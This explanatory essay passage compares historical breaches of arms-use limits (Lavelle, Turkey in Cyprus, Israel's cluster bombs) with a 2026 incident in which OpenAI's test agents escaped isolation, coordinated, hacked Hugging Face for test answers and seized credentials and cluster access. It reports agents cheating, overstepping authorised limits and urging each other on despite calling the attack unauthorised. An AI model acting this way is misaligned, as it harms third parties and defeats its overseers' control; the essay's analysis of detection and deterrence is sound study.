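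In 2010, President Barack Obama nominated Lavelle, who had died in 1979, for restoration to full general. The Senate committee declined to vote. Its chairman, Carl Levin, and its senior Republican, John McCain, wrote that declassified documents contradicted the claim that Lavelle had authority for the strikes. *Justice Rejected* (2011), an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports their view and disagrees with it. Congress restored one of his two lost ranks in the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year.

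Clodfelter argues that Lavelle never violated the rules and should get the other rank back. He argues convincingly that Lavelle's superiors encouraged the raids and then abandoned him. His claim that Lavelle broke no rules is harder to accept, given the Joint Chiefs' warning about Moc Chau and Lavelle's admission.

Lavelle halted the strikes in March, when the inspector general arrived. On 30 March North Vietnam invaded the South, and American aircraft were soon attacking the same kinds of targets every day with full permission. The punishment therefore had little time to deter other commanders from stretching this rule.

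### Turkey in Cyprus

The United States had explicitly told Turkey's government about the limit on its use of American military aid. In June 1964, Turkey was considering an invasion of Cyprus, where Greek and Turkish Cypriots were fighting. On 5 June, President Lyndon Johnson wrote to the prime minister, İsmet İnönü, reminding him that a 1947 agreement required Turkey to get American consent before using the aid for anything other than its original purpose. Johnson wrote that the United States would not consent to its use for an intervention in Cyprus. He also questioned whether NATO would protect Turkey if an invasion drew in the Soviet Union.

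İnönü disliked the letter, as Johnson's national security adviser acknowledged in a memorandum cited in the State Department's *The Acheson Mediation, June–September 1964*, but he accepted an invitation to Washington. The American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement Following Discussions With the Prime Minister of Turkey* records that the two leaders agreed on the urgent need for a negotiated settlement. Turkey did not invade that year, although its aircraft attacked Greek Cypriot positions in August. The condition on American arms may have contributed to this restraint, but the threat that NATO might not protect Turkey was probably more serious.

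In July 1974, after a coup backed by the military government in Greece, Turkey invaded Cyprus using American equipment. The invasion was public, but the president and Congress disagreed about whether Turkey had "substantially violated" the 1947 agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service. The administration suspended new credits and major new sales until 17 October but kept selling spare parts for equipment Turkey already had. Congress then imposed an embargo, and President Gerald Ford twice used waivers to delay it. The embargo was in force for 20 days in December but otherwise did not take effect until 5 February 1975, more than six months after the invasion.

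Congress lifted part of the American arms embargo on Turkey in October 1975, after Turkey had halted American operations at most of the bases on its territory. President Jimmy Carter lifted the rest on 26 September 1978. Turkish troops stayed in northern Cyprus throughout the embargo and are still there.

The earlier comparison weighed a customer's gain against its expected loss of supplies. In this case, detection (*d*) was certain and punishment (*s*) turned out to be likely. Turkey evidently valued the operation more than the supplies it stood to lose. It could also retaliate against its supplier, because the United States wanted the bases. The embargo may have made other customers more careful, but it did not undo the breach.

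### Israel's cluster bombs

When Israel invaded Lebanon in June 1982, the United States had to judge a less obvious breach. American officials were concerned that Israel had used American cluster bombs, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, against civilian targets. A 1952 agreement allowed Israel to use American equipment for much the same purposes as American arms export law allows, but not for aggression. Like the law, the agreement did not define its main terms, so it gave little guidance on which bombs Israel could use in which parts of a besieged city.

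On 15 July Ronald Reagan's administration determined that Israel "may" have violated the agreement. Four days later it announced a ban on new exports of cluster bombs to Israel. The ban lasted until November 1988 and applied only to the weapon in dispute.

Other cases under the same body of law went differently. Carter's administration found in 1978 and 1979 that Israel might have violated the agreement in Lebanon, but it suspended nothing. After Indonesia sent troops into East Timor in December 1975, the United States put new orders on hold for about half a year but kept delivering equipment that was already on the way. After Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in April 1982, the United States suspended its remaining deliveries to Argentina for less than five months. This record makes it hard for a customer to predict how the United States will respond to a breach.

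The limit on cluster bombs may not have held either. Israel used American cluster munitions in Lebanon again in 2006, and the State Department told Congress the following January that Israel might have broken its agreements.

### Agents that left their test

In July 2026 a group of AI agents (models that pursue a task over many steps by running programs) exceeded their limits while OpenAI was testing how well they could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI (2026), to measure the most the models could do, it ran them with reduced refusals and without the classifiers that screen its public products. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity, and agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how a public model would behave with its safeguards on.

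OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the events in more detail. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone on an isolated virtual computer without internet access. The agents got round the isolation, exchanged messages and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test. They obtained some private data and credentials there, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

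OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents had already found the required answer by cheating. They kept going because they had read that the test would also check their method. OpenAI's version did not check the method, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The rule was clear enough for the agents to notice it. A model of this kind writes out its reasoning before it acts, and in one passage an agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but noted that the goal was still a solution. Another agent stopped over the same problem, and a third posted a message telling it to go ahead within six minutes. These passages suggest that a clearer instruction would not have been enough, though they don't prove that the agents understood the rule as a person would.

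OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. One of its teams saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. The leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not know what this team had seen, or did not grasp its significance. They had the affected system rebuilt by 8 July and resumed testing, and the agents regained internet access the same day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several such signs.

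Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came three days later, and on 20 July the company linked its agents to the attack.

Outside reviewers have checked only part of this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, but that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of the missed signs in May therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, though it is credible partly because it embarrasses the company.

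### Why punishment does less to restrain an AI agent

| | Lavelle | Turkey | Israel | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the rule clear? | Open to dispute, and superiors hinted at a loose reading | Yes, from 1964 | No, the agreement left its terms undefined | Clear enough for agents to question their own actions |
| Who noticed? | A sergeant | Everyone | Washington, within weeks | An OpenAI team in May, then Hugging Face |
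| What followed? | Dismissal and loss of rank | A delayed embargo | A ban on one type of weapon | Withdrawal of the model and tighter controls |
| Did the limit hold? | Briefly, until the president lifted it | No | Doubtful | No, agents got round the first repair within a day |

Punishment deters a party that can foresee a loss and wants to avoid it. Lavelle had a career to lose, and Turkey needed spare parts. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its research model after the intrusion, which prevents further harm from that model. But the agents had already finished their runs, and the deactivation will not make a later model more cautious unless its developer trains or instructs it to be.

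Training is the nearest thing to punishment for an AI model. It makes rewarded behaviour more likely and penalised behaviour less likely, whether or not the model foresees the reward or penalty. It can therefore change conduct more directly than a threat, but it also reinforces any breach that succeeds undetected. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the test environment had become more common during one of the research model's training runs. Training had reinforced these attempts, which may have contributed to the intrusion.

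Suppose that a task is impossible to solve honestly, so that honest work earns nothing. Let *d* again be the chance of detection, *r* the reward for a breach that nobody notices, and *q* the penalty for one that somebody does. On average, training favours the breach when

(1 − *d*) × *r* > *d* × *q*

To discourage breaches, the penalty has to be more than 19 times the reward if the developer detects only one breach in twenty, but only slightly larger than the reward if the developer detects half. But a severe penalty may teach the model to hide a breach instead of avoiding it. Better detection lowers the expected reward from a breach and raises the expected penalty. Giving the model credit for reporting that it cannot solve a task also helps, because honest work then earns something. OpenAI names the lack of a safe way to give up as one cause of the intrusion.

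Agents are also less likely than people to report wrongdoing by their own side, as Sergeant Franks did. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons works because two people seldom share a bad intention. Many copies of one model may share the same fault, and in July the agents influenced one another through their messages. OpenAI is therefore investing in separate monitoring of its models' reasoning.

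Speed also makes prompt detection more important. Ryan could still prevent further raids by Lavelle after four months. The agents found usable Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and had extensive control of several of its computer clusters by 12 July, so a monitor that reported the intrusion after four days would have been too late to stop most of it.

A developer can also decline to release a model that exceeds its limits. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. That decision keeps the model's agents out of customers' systems, but the danger during testing remains. OpenAI had never planned to release the model that did most of the damage in July.
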